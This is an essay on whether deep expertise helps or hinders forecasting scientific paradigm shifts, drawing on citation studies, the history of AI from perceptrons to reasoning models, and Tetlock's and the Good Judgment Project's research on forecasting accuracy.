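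Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, replied that the index measures citing habits. If only three later papers cite a paper or its references, and two cite the paper alone while the third cites both, the paper scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, though nobody would call it a breakthrough. In the study's own data for 2010, the index ranked Iraq and Nigeria as the most disruptive countries, with positive scores for at least 56% of their papers, compared with 27% in China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in some countries may simply be replacing international references with local ones.

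This objection is serious, but the age pattern doesn't depend entirely on the index. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also questions whether the index captures paradigm-shifting work, but it reports that several alternative measures fall with academic age too, though less strongly.

The pattern could also come from who stays in science. Park Jonghwa, a biomedical engineer quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, said that people with disruptive tendencies may leave academia early. But the Science study found the same decline among 64,385 scientists whose careers had lasted at least forty years, and early departures can't explain a change within that group. Attrition may even make the decline look smaller than it is. The economist Gerald Marschke, who has studied attrition among scientists, told SciTechDaily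 that the older ones "have stood the test of time" but are on average no longer at their best.

The evidence that older scientists resist new ideas is weaker. In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) used a language-processing program to sort 236 million citations into critical and constructive ones. The share of scientists' papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over thirty years of a career, and the targets were disproportionately younger scientists. But the program counted any citation that contrasted or compared two pieces of work as critical, even if the author merely noted a different result.

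Some of the same research points to incentives rather than closed minds as a cause of resistance. Cui and colleagues found that scientists who succeed early come to rely on older references faster than those who succeed late, perhaps because they keep returning to the work that made them known. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, the Science study compared preprints with their published versions and found that older reviewers push authors to cite older work. *Displacing Science* (2024) reports that the NIH and the National Science Foundation tend to fund research that recombines ideas rather than displaces them.

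Experienced scientists do not always hold new ideas back. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* used the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 to identify new ideas and the papers that built on them. Younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas, but the teams most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually runs the laboratory.

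Age is only a rough measure of depth of expertise. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how narrowly scientists work. They found that the number of fields a scientist has worked in, *F*, grows with the number of papers, *N*, roughly as *F* ∝ *N*^β. For Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, β was 0.72, so each doubling of his output increased his number of fields by about 65%. For Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialist physicist, β was 0.23, so each doubling increased his number of fields by about 17%.

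Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the quarter who moved most between fields were more likely to publish highly disruptive papers at every career stage than the quarter who moved least. Disruption declined with age in both groups, but late in their careers the frequent movers still published such papers about as often as the specialists had early in theirs.

This may be weaker evidence that narrowness is a handicap than it first appears, because Lin and colleagues used the same disputed index, which may inflate the scores of people who switch fields. A newcomer may cite work from their old field that readers in the new one have no reason to cite, which would raise the score even if the paper did not displace any earlier work. Scientists also choose whether to switch, so those with more original ideas may be more willing to do so.

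### Why resistance can be reasonable

Most radical proposals fail, so people who reject them are usually right. Suppose one of fifty proposals succeeds. A sceptic who rejects all fifty is right 98% of the time but misses the one that matters. A more perceptive evaluator who backs ten, including the one that succeeds, is right about that one and the forty rejections, or 82% of the time. The sceptic is therefore right more often despite having worse judgement.

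Whether it is better to back every proposal or reject every proposal depends on how much a success is worth. If each proposal takes one unit of resources to try and a success is worth 20 units, backing all fifty loses 30, so rejecting them all is better. If a success is worth 500, backing them all gains 450. The perceptive evaluator gains 10 units in the first case and 490 in the second.

A researcher can also refuse to work on a radical idea and still forecast its chances well. One who gives each of the fifty proposals a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated, and may sensibly decline to spend a career on any of them. Someone who thinks all fifty are impossible would also decline, and only a scoring rule that penalizes mistaken forecasts of 0% as heavily as the logarithmic rule does would clearly distinguish the two forecasters.

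The studies of Darwin and plate tectonics can't separate good judgement from a general willingness to accept new theories, because both theories succeeded. A scientist who accepted every new theory would have been among the first to accept these two. To tell the difference, researchers would have to examine what the same scientists thought of theories that failed.

Resistance to a new idea can also strengthen it. Einstein spent his later years criticising quantum mechanics and devising paradoxes meant to expose its flaws. Physicists later observed some of those paradoxes, which, as Cui and colleagues note, only entrenched the theory. Einstein rejected the new paradigm even though he understood it well enough to find some of its strangest consequences.

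Azoulay and colleagues suggest that even gatekeeping could help a young field make steady progress from shared assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of controlling a field might encourage scientists to take risks. They don't know whether these benefits outweigh the harm of keeping outsiders away.

### Before the new paradigm exists

In all of these studies, the new idea already existed when scientists responded to it. The scientists Hull and colleagues studied could read Darwin's book. The evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' study were given proposals of about six pages. They had to judge future impact, but nobody checked their scores against what happened later. The disruption index can't be calculated for a paper until other people have cited it.

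Predicting a paradigm shift is a different task from accepting one. A naturalist who rejected Darwin's theory in 1860 might have said ten years earlier that biology was due for an upheaval, and one who accepted it at once might not have expected it. Testing whether deep expertise helped or hurt their forecasts would require dated predictions from before 1859, made by naturalists with different depths of expertise and by educated people outside the field.

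## How AI researchers judged earlier shifts in their own field

AI researchers have left many dated predictions about their own field. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. Two years before the deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the chess program Simon helped to write. A computer did beat the world champion in 1997, and AI systems have since proved important theorems. Simon had helped to found the field, yet he expected these changes decades too soon. Experts are commonly said to see change too late, so a fair test must also count the times they expected it too early.

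### Perceptrons

In the late 1950s, two approaches to AI competed for attention and money. Researchers in symbolic AI wrote programs that applied explicit rules to symbols that stood for facts. Frank Rosenblatt, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples. Its output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. A training rule adjusts the weights when the answer is wrong.

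In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published proofs of what perceptrons could not do. The simplest example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit adds the weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, of whichever inputs are on, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *θ*. Either input alone must switch the unit on, so *w*₁ > *θ* and *w*₂ > *θ*. With both inputs off, the total is zero and the unit must stay off, so *θ* can't be negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ* ≥ *θ*, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

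Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. For example, both weights can be 1 and the threshold 0.5, with the hidden unit subtracting 2 whenever both inputs are on. One input alone then gives a total of 1, which passes the threshold, and both together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which doesn't.

Neural network researchers already knew this in the early 1960s, but they had no good way to train networks with hidden units. Minsky and Papert wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension [to multiple layers] is sterile", and called it an important research problem to find out whether they were right. In the 1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. Minsky and Papert turned out to be wrong, as networks with many layers now underlie all the leading AI systems.

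For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved. Minsky had worked on neural networks himself. Charles Rosen, who worked on them at the Stanford Research Institute, told Olazaran that Minsky had abandoned the field after little success and was upset to see Rosenblatt become famous for it. The specialists who had stayed longer judged its prospects more accurately. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, wrote in a 1970 review that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". Bernard Widrow, who had led another neural network group, thought the proofs were good mathematics but irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had studied.

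These specialists were right about the direction of the field but far too early. Rosenblatt spent his last years on a machine called Tobermory, which was supposed to see a mouse run across the room, hear it squeak and say aloud what it was. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt's work through the US Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

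The proofs probably did less to end neural network research than is often thought. Widrow had moved into signal processing years before the book appeared, and Rosen's group took up robotics after its neural network funding ran out in 1966. The Office of Naval Research could offer Rosenblatt only small grants, while ARPA, the defence research agency with millions to spend, backed symbolic AI. In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argued that people came to read the proofs as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI had become the established approach. Olazaran, a sociologist, doubts that evidence alone ever settles a scientific dispute. Even readers who don't share that doubt can see from the dates that people had reasons to leave neural networks besides thinking they would fail.

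### Dreyfus and the limits of symbolic AI

Dreyfus came to AI from outside. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, recruited him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate the AI research of Simon and Allen Newell (Brey, 2001). Dreyfus argued that people cope with everyday situations without spelling them out. They tolerate ambiguity, tell what is essential from what isn't, and stay half aware of their surroundings. He thought a programmer, who has to make the context explicit, would either leave out something important or never finish.

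On this basis Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four groups. He thought digital computers could handle simple association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal problems, such as draughts. He thought they would manage chess, Go and difficult theorems only to a small extent. He called understanding natural language and recognising varied or distorted patterns "totally intractable".

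Symbolic AI researchers disagreed at the time but ran into much the same trouble. Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". A few years later, after attempts to write down common sense had stalled, he told a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. In their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the Dreyfus brothers note that Terry Winograd also lost faith. He had written one of the most admired symbolic programs, which obeyed commands about a small world of toy blocks. Years of failed attempts probably did more than the philosophical argument to change such researchers' minds.

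Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not capture common sense, but he concluded too broadly that machines able to deal with everyday situations would have to be "entirely different from present digital computers". Today's language models run on digital computers and translate well, and they learn context from examples instead of needing people to write it down. He was also wrong about chess and Go, where computers now beat every human player. He had noticed that programs without human rules of thumb had done as well as programs with them, or better, in every comparison up to then, but he still expected such programs to fail because there were too many possible moves.

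In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers wrote that events had vindicated Rosenblatt, but they suspected that neural networks were merely getting "a deserved chance to fail". A network can generalise from its examples in many ways, and they thought it might need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, to generalise in ways people find sensible. Language models have no such body, yet they generalise well enough to hold a conversation on almost any subject. It is less settled whether a system can act sensibly in the physical world without something like a body.

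Dreyfus was only partly an outsider. He had deep expertise in a branch of philosophy in which philosophers had spent decades trying to describe everyday understanding, and his brother Stuart was an applied mathematician who in 1962 had simplified the derivation of what became backpropagation. So his case is poor evidence that a generalist would have done as well.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

Neural networks fell out of favour twice. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, concedes that backpropagation didn't meet its advocates' very high expectations in the 1980s. In *How a stubborn computer scientist accidentally launched the deep learning boom*, the journalist Timothy Lee recalls that an AI course he took at Princeton in 2008 gave him the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. Many researchers had moved on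 to methods with more elegant mathematics.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto laboratory produced AlexNet, was the best-known dissenter. He had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, which makes him about as deep a specialist as the field has had. But AlexNet also needed ImageNet and CUDA, which his group didn't make. ImageNet is a very large set of labelled pictures that the vision researcher Fei-Fei Li assembled after a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". CUDA is software that let programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for other calculations. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, for persisting with CUDA when many people doubted its value. Unlike Hinton, neither Li nor Huang was a longstanding neural network specialist.

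Doubting neural networks in the 1990s was more reasonable than it looks now, because the networks of that time had too little data and computing power. A researcher who rejected them then and never reconsidered made the same mistake as the chess specialists who dismissed a plan that had become workable again.

Many of the sceptics changed their minds once they saw the right evidence. One vision researcher had told Hinton that the field would believe only results on the real-world pictures it already used. Hinton took the advice, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, which used such pictures, by a large margin. The same researcher later judged the AlexNet paper the most influential in machine learning and computer vision in five years. These experts had set a standard of proof in advance and accepted the result when a rival method met it, though they hadn't expected it to.

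### Scaling language models

Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019) that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but simpler methods that use far more computation later overtake those programs. In chess, most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion. Sutton saw a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

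The essay offers a reason why knowledgeable people would make this mistake. Researchers plan for the computing power they will have during a project, but it grows far more over longer periods. If the price of computation halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 2.8 times as much after three years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A chess expert's insights might well improve a program more than 2.8 times the computation would, but rarely more than a thousand times the computation would.

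Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is probably the best argument from AI's own history that deep knowledge can mislead. But the knowledge that misled researchers was mostly about chess, speech or vision. The people who beat them were often deep specialists in search or learning, and Sutton himself had worked on reinforcement learning for about forty years. The essay's examples are also all problems where using more computation eventually worked best. They leave out the many times researchers added computation and gained little, so they can't show how often someone who always bet on computation would have been right. Sutton also grants that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image.

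Rodney Brooks, a roboticist with decades in the field, replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He associated Sutton's view with many of the people newer to AI.

Some of the most important work on scaling did come from newcomers. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both trained as theoretical physicists, reported that language models improve very regularly with size. With enough data and training, a model's loss, a logarithmic measure of its error in predicting the next piece of text, fell in proportion to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of adjustable weights. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces its loss by about 16%.

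That let researchers forecast a bigger model's loss before building it, though not which new abilities would come with the lower loss. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. The newcomers made mistakes too. They advised anyone with ten times more computing power to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow by about the same factor, just over three.

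### What language researchers thought in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. The analysis covered 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who had done so. Americans were overrepresented, and nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in universities.

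| Statement in the 2022 survey | Agreed | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | Open: scale has brought large gains, but developers have also added new kinds of training |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | No support so far: leading language models have none built in |
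| Some important problems will require strong assumptions designed by experts | 51% | Little support so far |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | Still disputed, partly because people define understanding differently |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will clearly draw on recent linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | Due in 2030 |
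| Funding and jobs in NLP will fall by at least half within ten years | 30% | Due in 2032, but investment in AI has grown enormously |

The survey also asked respondents to guess how their colleagues would answer. On average they guessed that 47% would agree with the first statement, almost three times the true figure and the largest gap in the survey. The field's conversation in 2022 made belief in scaling seem much more common than it was. Respondents also underestimated support for the statements about linguistic structure and expert-designed assumptions. Those who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points.

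The 83% of experts who rejected the statement about scaling could still have expected almost everything that language models have done since, because the statement covers every important problem in the field and rules out any new technique. The answers about linguistic structure look worse in hindsight. The best systems at the time already did without it, and Michael and colleagues were surprised that so many respondents expected the trend to reverse. People who have spent years studying linguistic structure may be inclined to think machines will need it, which would fit the common claim that deep expertise makes researchers worse at anticipating paradigm shifts. But these respondents agreed only that *some* important problem will need linguistic structure, so nobody can yet prove them wrong.

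### Reasoning models and the 2025 survey

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, some experts on planning doubted that language models could plan. Subbarao Kambhampati had worked on automated planning for decades and was a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He and his students tested language models on puzzles about stacking blocks. When they replaced the usual words with misleading ones, no language model before OpenAI's o1-preview solved even 5% of the puzzles. o1-preview solved about 53% of them, and about 98% of the ordinary version. The group published these results within weeks and treated the new models as a different kind of system. Their doubts were accurate for the earlier models, but a prediction that developers would need to abandon language models to fix the problem would have been wrong.

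Some of the people who expected longer thinking to help were specialists from another part of AI. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, had built champion poker programs, which played far better when they searched for longer before acting. In 2019, Sutton had named search and learning as the two methods that make use of unlimited computation, and reasoning models combine reinforcement learning with extra computation for each answer.

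Six months after o1 appeared, AAAI published a report on the future of AI research, led by its outgoing president, Francesca Rossi. The report covers 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel also surveyed 475 people, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The Decoder reports that 60% thought at least half of the methods would have to be symbolic to achieve human-like thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, complained that companies had invested vast sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results, according to TechSpot.

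By late 2026, AI systems were proving famous open conjectures in mathematics and often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many people in early 2025 expected much less from language models, but these results don't settle the survey question. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, and the question leaves unclear whether a reasoning model is a scaled-up version of the current approach or a new one. A defender of symbolic methods could also point out that symbolic programs check some of the new proofs, although neural networks find them.

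Two-thirds of the survey's respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, according to an online post by Teun van der Weij. Academics usually have less access to the largest models, so the result may reflect where the respondents worked more than how much they knew.

### Depth of expertise or position in the field

Hinton and Sutton had each spent about forty years on their approach when events began to favour it. Kaplan had spent at most a few years in AI, and Dreyfus had never worked in it. All four saw something that most researchers missed, so depth of expertise can't be what determines who anticipates change. The four were also alike in that none had built a career on the method that was about to lose ground.

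Researchers' traditions and what they stand to lose therefore seem to explain their judgments better than depth of expertise does. Rosenblatt expected neural networks to succeed, Simon expected the same of symbolic programs, and half of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 thought linguistic structure would turn out to be necessary. A researcher's surroundings also seem to matter. In the 2022 survey, 61% of respondents in the United States thought a model trained only on text could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. A difference in depth seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

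But if most people expect their own tradition to win, the ones who turn out to be right needn't have had any special foresight. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières describe how symbolic researchers long mocked and ostracised the people who worked on neural networks. Those who persisted are easy to admire because they won. Douglas Lenat also persisted, working for almost forty years on Cyc, a project he began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. If Cyc had produced the first machine to hold a good conversation, Lenat would now be the standard example of a lone specialist whom the field ignored.

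The same selection affects which outsiders are remembered. People remember Dreyfus partly because so much of his criticism held up. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that human mathematicians have insights no computer could reach by calculation. AI systems now prove theorems that eluded mathematicians for decades, and writers who praise outsiders' foresight seldom mention him. Most of the physicists who moved into AI and backed the wrong idea left no famous paper, so Kaplan's success is weak evidence of how often newcomers are right.

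When someone expected a shift to happen matters as much as who predicted it. Someone who said in 1988 that neural networks would soon transform AI would have been wrong for more than two decades. By 2015 that person would have looked brilliant in hindsight, even though anyone scoring the forecast in 2000 would have thought it foolish.

### Predictions that language models will be superseded

Several of the people who were right about earlier shifts now expect another. Yann LeCun has worked on neural networks since the 1980s and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model at the centre of AI systems within three to five years. He later left Meta to build systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves, mainly from video and other sensory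 data.

One of LeCun's arguments is that text contains too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. Critics reply that most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, that people born blind learn to reason well, and that developers now train models on images and video too.

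LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each word has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course and the model can't recover, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for a thousand words and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand. The calculation is correct, but the assumption that a model can't recover has turned out to be wrong for reasoning models, which often notice a mistake and go back to fix it. Otherwise, long proofs and day-long programming tasks would be almost impossible for them.

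In 2022, LeCun predicted that a model trained only on text, however large, would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations. This doesn't refute his broader argument about learning from the physical world, but it suggests he underestimated how much of that world people describe in writing.

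Sutton has a different objection to language models. In a 2025 interview he called them a dead end because they learn to imitate what people say and do not keep learning from the results of their own actions. Many readers had taken the success of language models as the best confirmation of *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton thinks it may become another example of the mistake the essay describes, since the models depend on human knowledge in the form of text and could lose to systems that learn from experience. Defenders of language models usually reply that imitation is a good place to start, and that developers already add reinforcement learning, in which models do learn from results. The disagreement is partly about whether models trained this way still belong to the same paradigm, so both sides could claim to have been right if a future system began as a language model but kept learning while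 in use.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and later helped lead OpenAI's push for scale, said in late 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models still generalise much worse than people. But Geoffrey Hinton argues that language models already understand what they say, and has warned since 2023 that AI may soon become more intelligent than people.

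Hinton and LeCun have similar depth of expertise, and both worked on neural networks during the decades when few other researchers did. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher. Yet they disagree about how far language models can go, and neither depth of expertise nor position in the field explains why. LeCun's forecast can be checked between 2028 and 2030.

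## Experts and generalists in forecasting outside AI

Forecasts of world politics have been scored for much longer than forecasts of AI, and the belief that experts predict badly comes mostly from one study of political forecasting. Starting in the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved forecasting. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The study covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*).

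### The 2005 study of political experts

A typical question had three possible outcomes. An expert might have to divide ten points among GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Tetlock compared the experts' answers with those of an imaginary chimpanzee that gave every outcome the same chance, and with formulas that extended recent trends.

*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a formula that predicted more of the same. More elaborate statistical models did far better, explaining 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*.

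A formula that predicts more of the same can never predict a break in a trend, but it was more accurate than the experts because breaks are rare and experts who predict them are usually wrong about which ones will happen. In a 2017 Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. Over a year or two, then, the usual mistake is the opposite of experts' supposed failure to anticipate change.

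In the Bet On It post *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimpanzees guessing at random. Tetlock had left out questions with obvious answers, such as whether Iceland will build nuclear weapons, on which any expert would easily beat random guessing. This is a good reason not to equate experts with chimpanzees, but it doesn't help experts against the formula, which would also answer the Iceland question correctly.

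The "dilettantes" in the main comparison of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* had doctorates too and were forecasting outside their own specialty, so that comparison doesn't show that experts do no better than well-informed amateurs, although people often cite the book for that claim. The only real amateurs were psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, who did much worse than the experts and worse than chance. Gardner and Tetlock concluded that knowledge stops adding much accuracy at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. Even if they are right, the study can't show that skilled generalists beat experts, because it included no group chosen for forecasting skill. It also offered no prizes and promised anonymity, so the experts had little reason to try hard.

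Experts with more education or experience were no more accurate, and famous ones were slightly less so. Accuracy depended on how they thought. Tetlock called people who apply one big theory to everything hedgehogs, and people who combine many partial explanations foxes. Foxes did better than chance, while hedgehogs did worse. Foxes also revised their beliefs more when events surprised them. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they made 59% of the revision that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If the evidence called for lowering an estimate by 20 percentage points, a typical fox would have lowered it by about 12 points and a typical hedgehog by about 4.

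Tetlock's foxes forecast better inside their own specialty than outside it, while his hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. This is probably the best evidence in political forecasting that deep knowledge can do harm, though it applies only to people who think like hedgehogs. The difference would also explain why experts as a whole gained so little from working on their own subject. However, Tetlock found this distinction by searching through many possible explanations, which makes a chance result more likely. The later tournaments gave it some support, since open-minded thinkers did better in those too.

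Open-mindedness has its own drawbacks. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, and split the question into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the experts' added up to 158% on average, and those of the foxes, the more open-minded experts, to 209%. Someone who can imagine a dozen ways for deep learning to be replaced could easily give them too much total probability as well.

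The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. People with opposing theories made opposing mistakes, which cancelled out in the average. Researchers who all share one paradigm would benefit much less from averaging.

### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

IARPA's forecasting contest allowed Tetlock and Barbara Mellers to look for forecasting skill directly. Over the first two years, 743 participants in their Good Judgment Project made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes them as above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so they were not typical members of the public.

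Each year the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of twelve. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average, although some experts whom the organisers consulted had thought they were mostly lucky and expected it to fall soon. In the second year, five teams of superforecasters beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth year. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* also found that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, and that intelligence tests taken beforehand help to predict who will be accurate.

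Some people are therefore better at forecasting than others, and a tournament can be used to identify them. But the superforecasters had beaten other volunteers, not specialists in each subject. The contest also left out the events most like a paradigm shift. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable estimate would be between 10% and 90%. By the Lindy rule, the chance that something as important as deep learning would arrive within a year was 1/17, or about 6%, which is below that range.

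Much of the project's success came from how it combined forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit better recruits, training and teamwork with an improvement of roughly 10% each. They credit extremising, which moves the average forecast closer to 0% or 100%, with a further 35% over a plain average. Tetlock explained the reasoning in the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. If several people with different evidence each think an event is 70% likely, their combined evidence should usually justify a higher figure.

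One way to do this is to square the odds. Odds of 70 to 30 become 4,900 to 900, a probability of about 84.5%. If such events happen 84.5% of the time, the adjustment lowers the expected Brier score from 0.152 to 0.131, a 14% improvement, even though the forecasters have no new information.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret information. The claim spread widely. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a paper from the company that grew out of the project, gave the figure as "over 30%".

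The study usually cited for this is a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the contest at IARPA, and three colleagues. It used 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts, with an average Brier score of 0.15 compared with their 0.23.

But the paper compared two groups' combined forecasts, rather than superforecasters with analysts. The project's score came from a pool of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. An algorithm weighted their forecasts by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' score came from a prediction market, where they traded shares in outcomes for points and the price served as the forecast. Few people traded in it, and thin markets tend to be less accurate. The comparison therefore doesn't separate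 the forecasters' skill from the effect of how their forecasts were combined.

The same study included other ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts, and the result depended heavily on which one was used.

| How the project combined its forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Weighted and extremised pool | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About 10% better, which could be chance |
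| Plain average | Notably worse |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, because both groups used a market. The other two rows suggest that the method mattered more than who was forecasting. Nobody knows how well the analysts would have done with the weighted and extremised pool.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, raised these problems in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Their first version also said that superforecasters had beaten the analysts. A commenter, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the winning pool was mostly ordinary volunteers. Good Judgment confirmed that no pool in the study was made up only of superforecasters, and Leech and Yagudin corrected the text. The mistake was easy to make, since Tetlock, Mellers and their colleagues had described the study the same way in 2017.

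In another reply, Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting in government, noted that the analysts may not have been forecasting their own subjects. A specialist in the Horn of Africa could have been trading on the price of the rouble. Even a clear win over these analysts would therefore have been weak evidence that generalists beat specialists.

Two senior staff at Good Judgment, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, accepted that no direct comparison existed but offered an indirect one. In the contest's fourth year, the project's superforecaster-only prediction market was about as accurate as the weighted and extremised pool. Since that pool had clearly beaten the analysts' market a year earlier, a superforecasters' market would probably have beaten it too.

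This argument is reasonable, and it removes much of the problem with the method because it ends up comparing one market with another. But it combines results from two different years and sets of questions, and it compares the best 2% of one group with analysts who hadn't been selected for accuracy. The best 2% of the analysts might have done just as well.

Ignatius's source remains unclear. When his column appeared, fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed. Ruhl said someone had leaked early results, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggested the results might have come from the previous year.

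Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and most of those were poor. In some, the experts had goals besides accuracy, and others had too few experts to produce a good combined forecast. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), they wrote that the best forecasters probably have an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probability, which is much less impressive than beating people with access to state secrets by 30%.

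### Predicting experiments and epidemics

Economists have run a fairer test. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) paid thousands of online workers to press two keys in turn for ten minutes, with different incentives for different groups. Some earned more for each hundred presses, for example, while others earned money for charity. DellaVigna and Pope then showed 208 academic experts the results for three groups and asked them to predict the results for the other fifteen. Students and online workers did the same forecasting task.

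In DellaVigna and Pope's study of how incentives affect key-pressing, the academics' estimates were closer than those of the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. Academics with more citations, higher rank or experience of similar experiments were neither more nor less accurate than the other academics. This is close to a direct test of whether deeper expertise makes forecasts worse, because everyone answered the same questions with the same information. DellaVigna and Pope could also identify a group of non-experts who rivalled the academics, partly from their accuracy on a few of the predictions. But key-pressing is a stable task, and predicting how people will respond to a bonus is quite unlike predicting a change in a field's methods.

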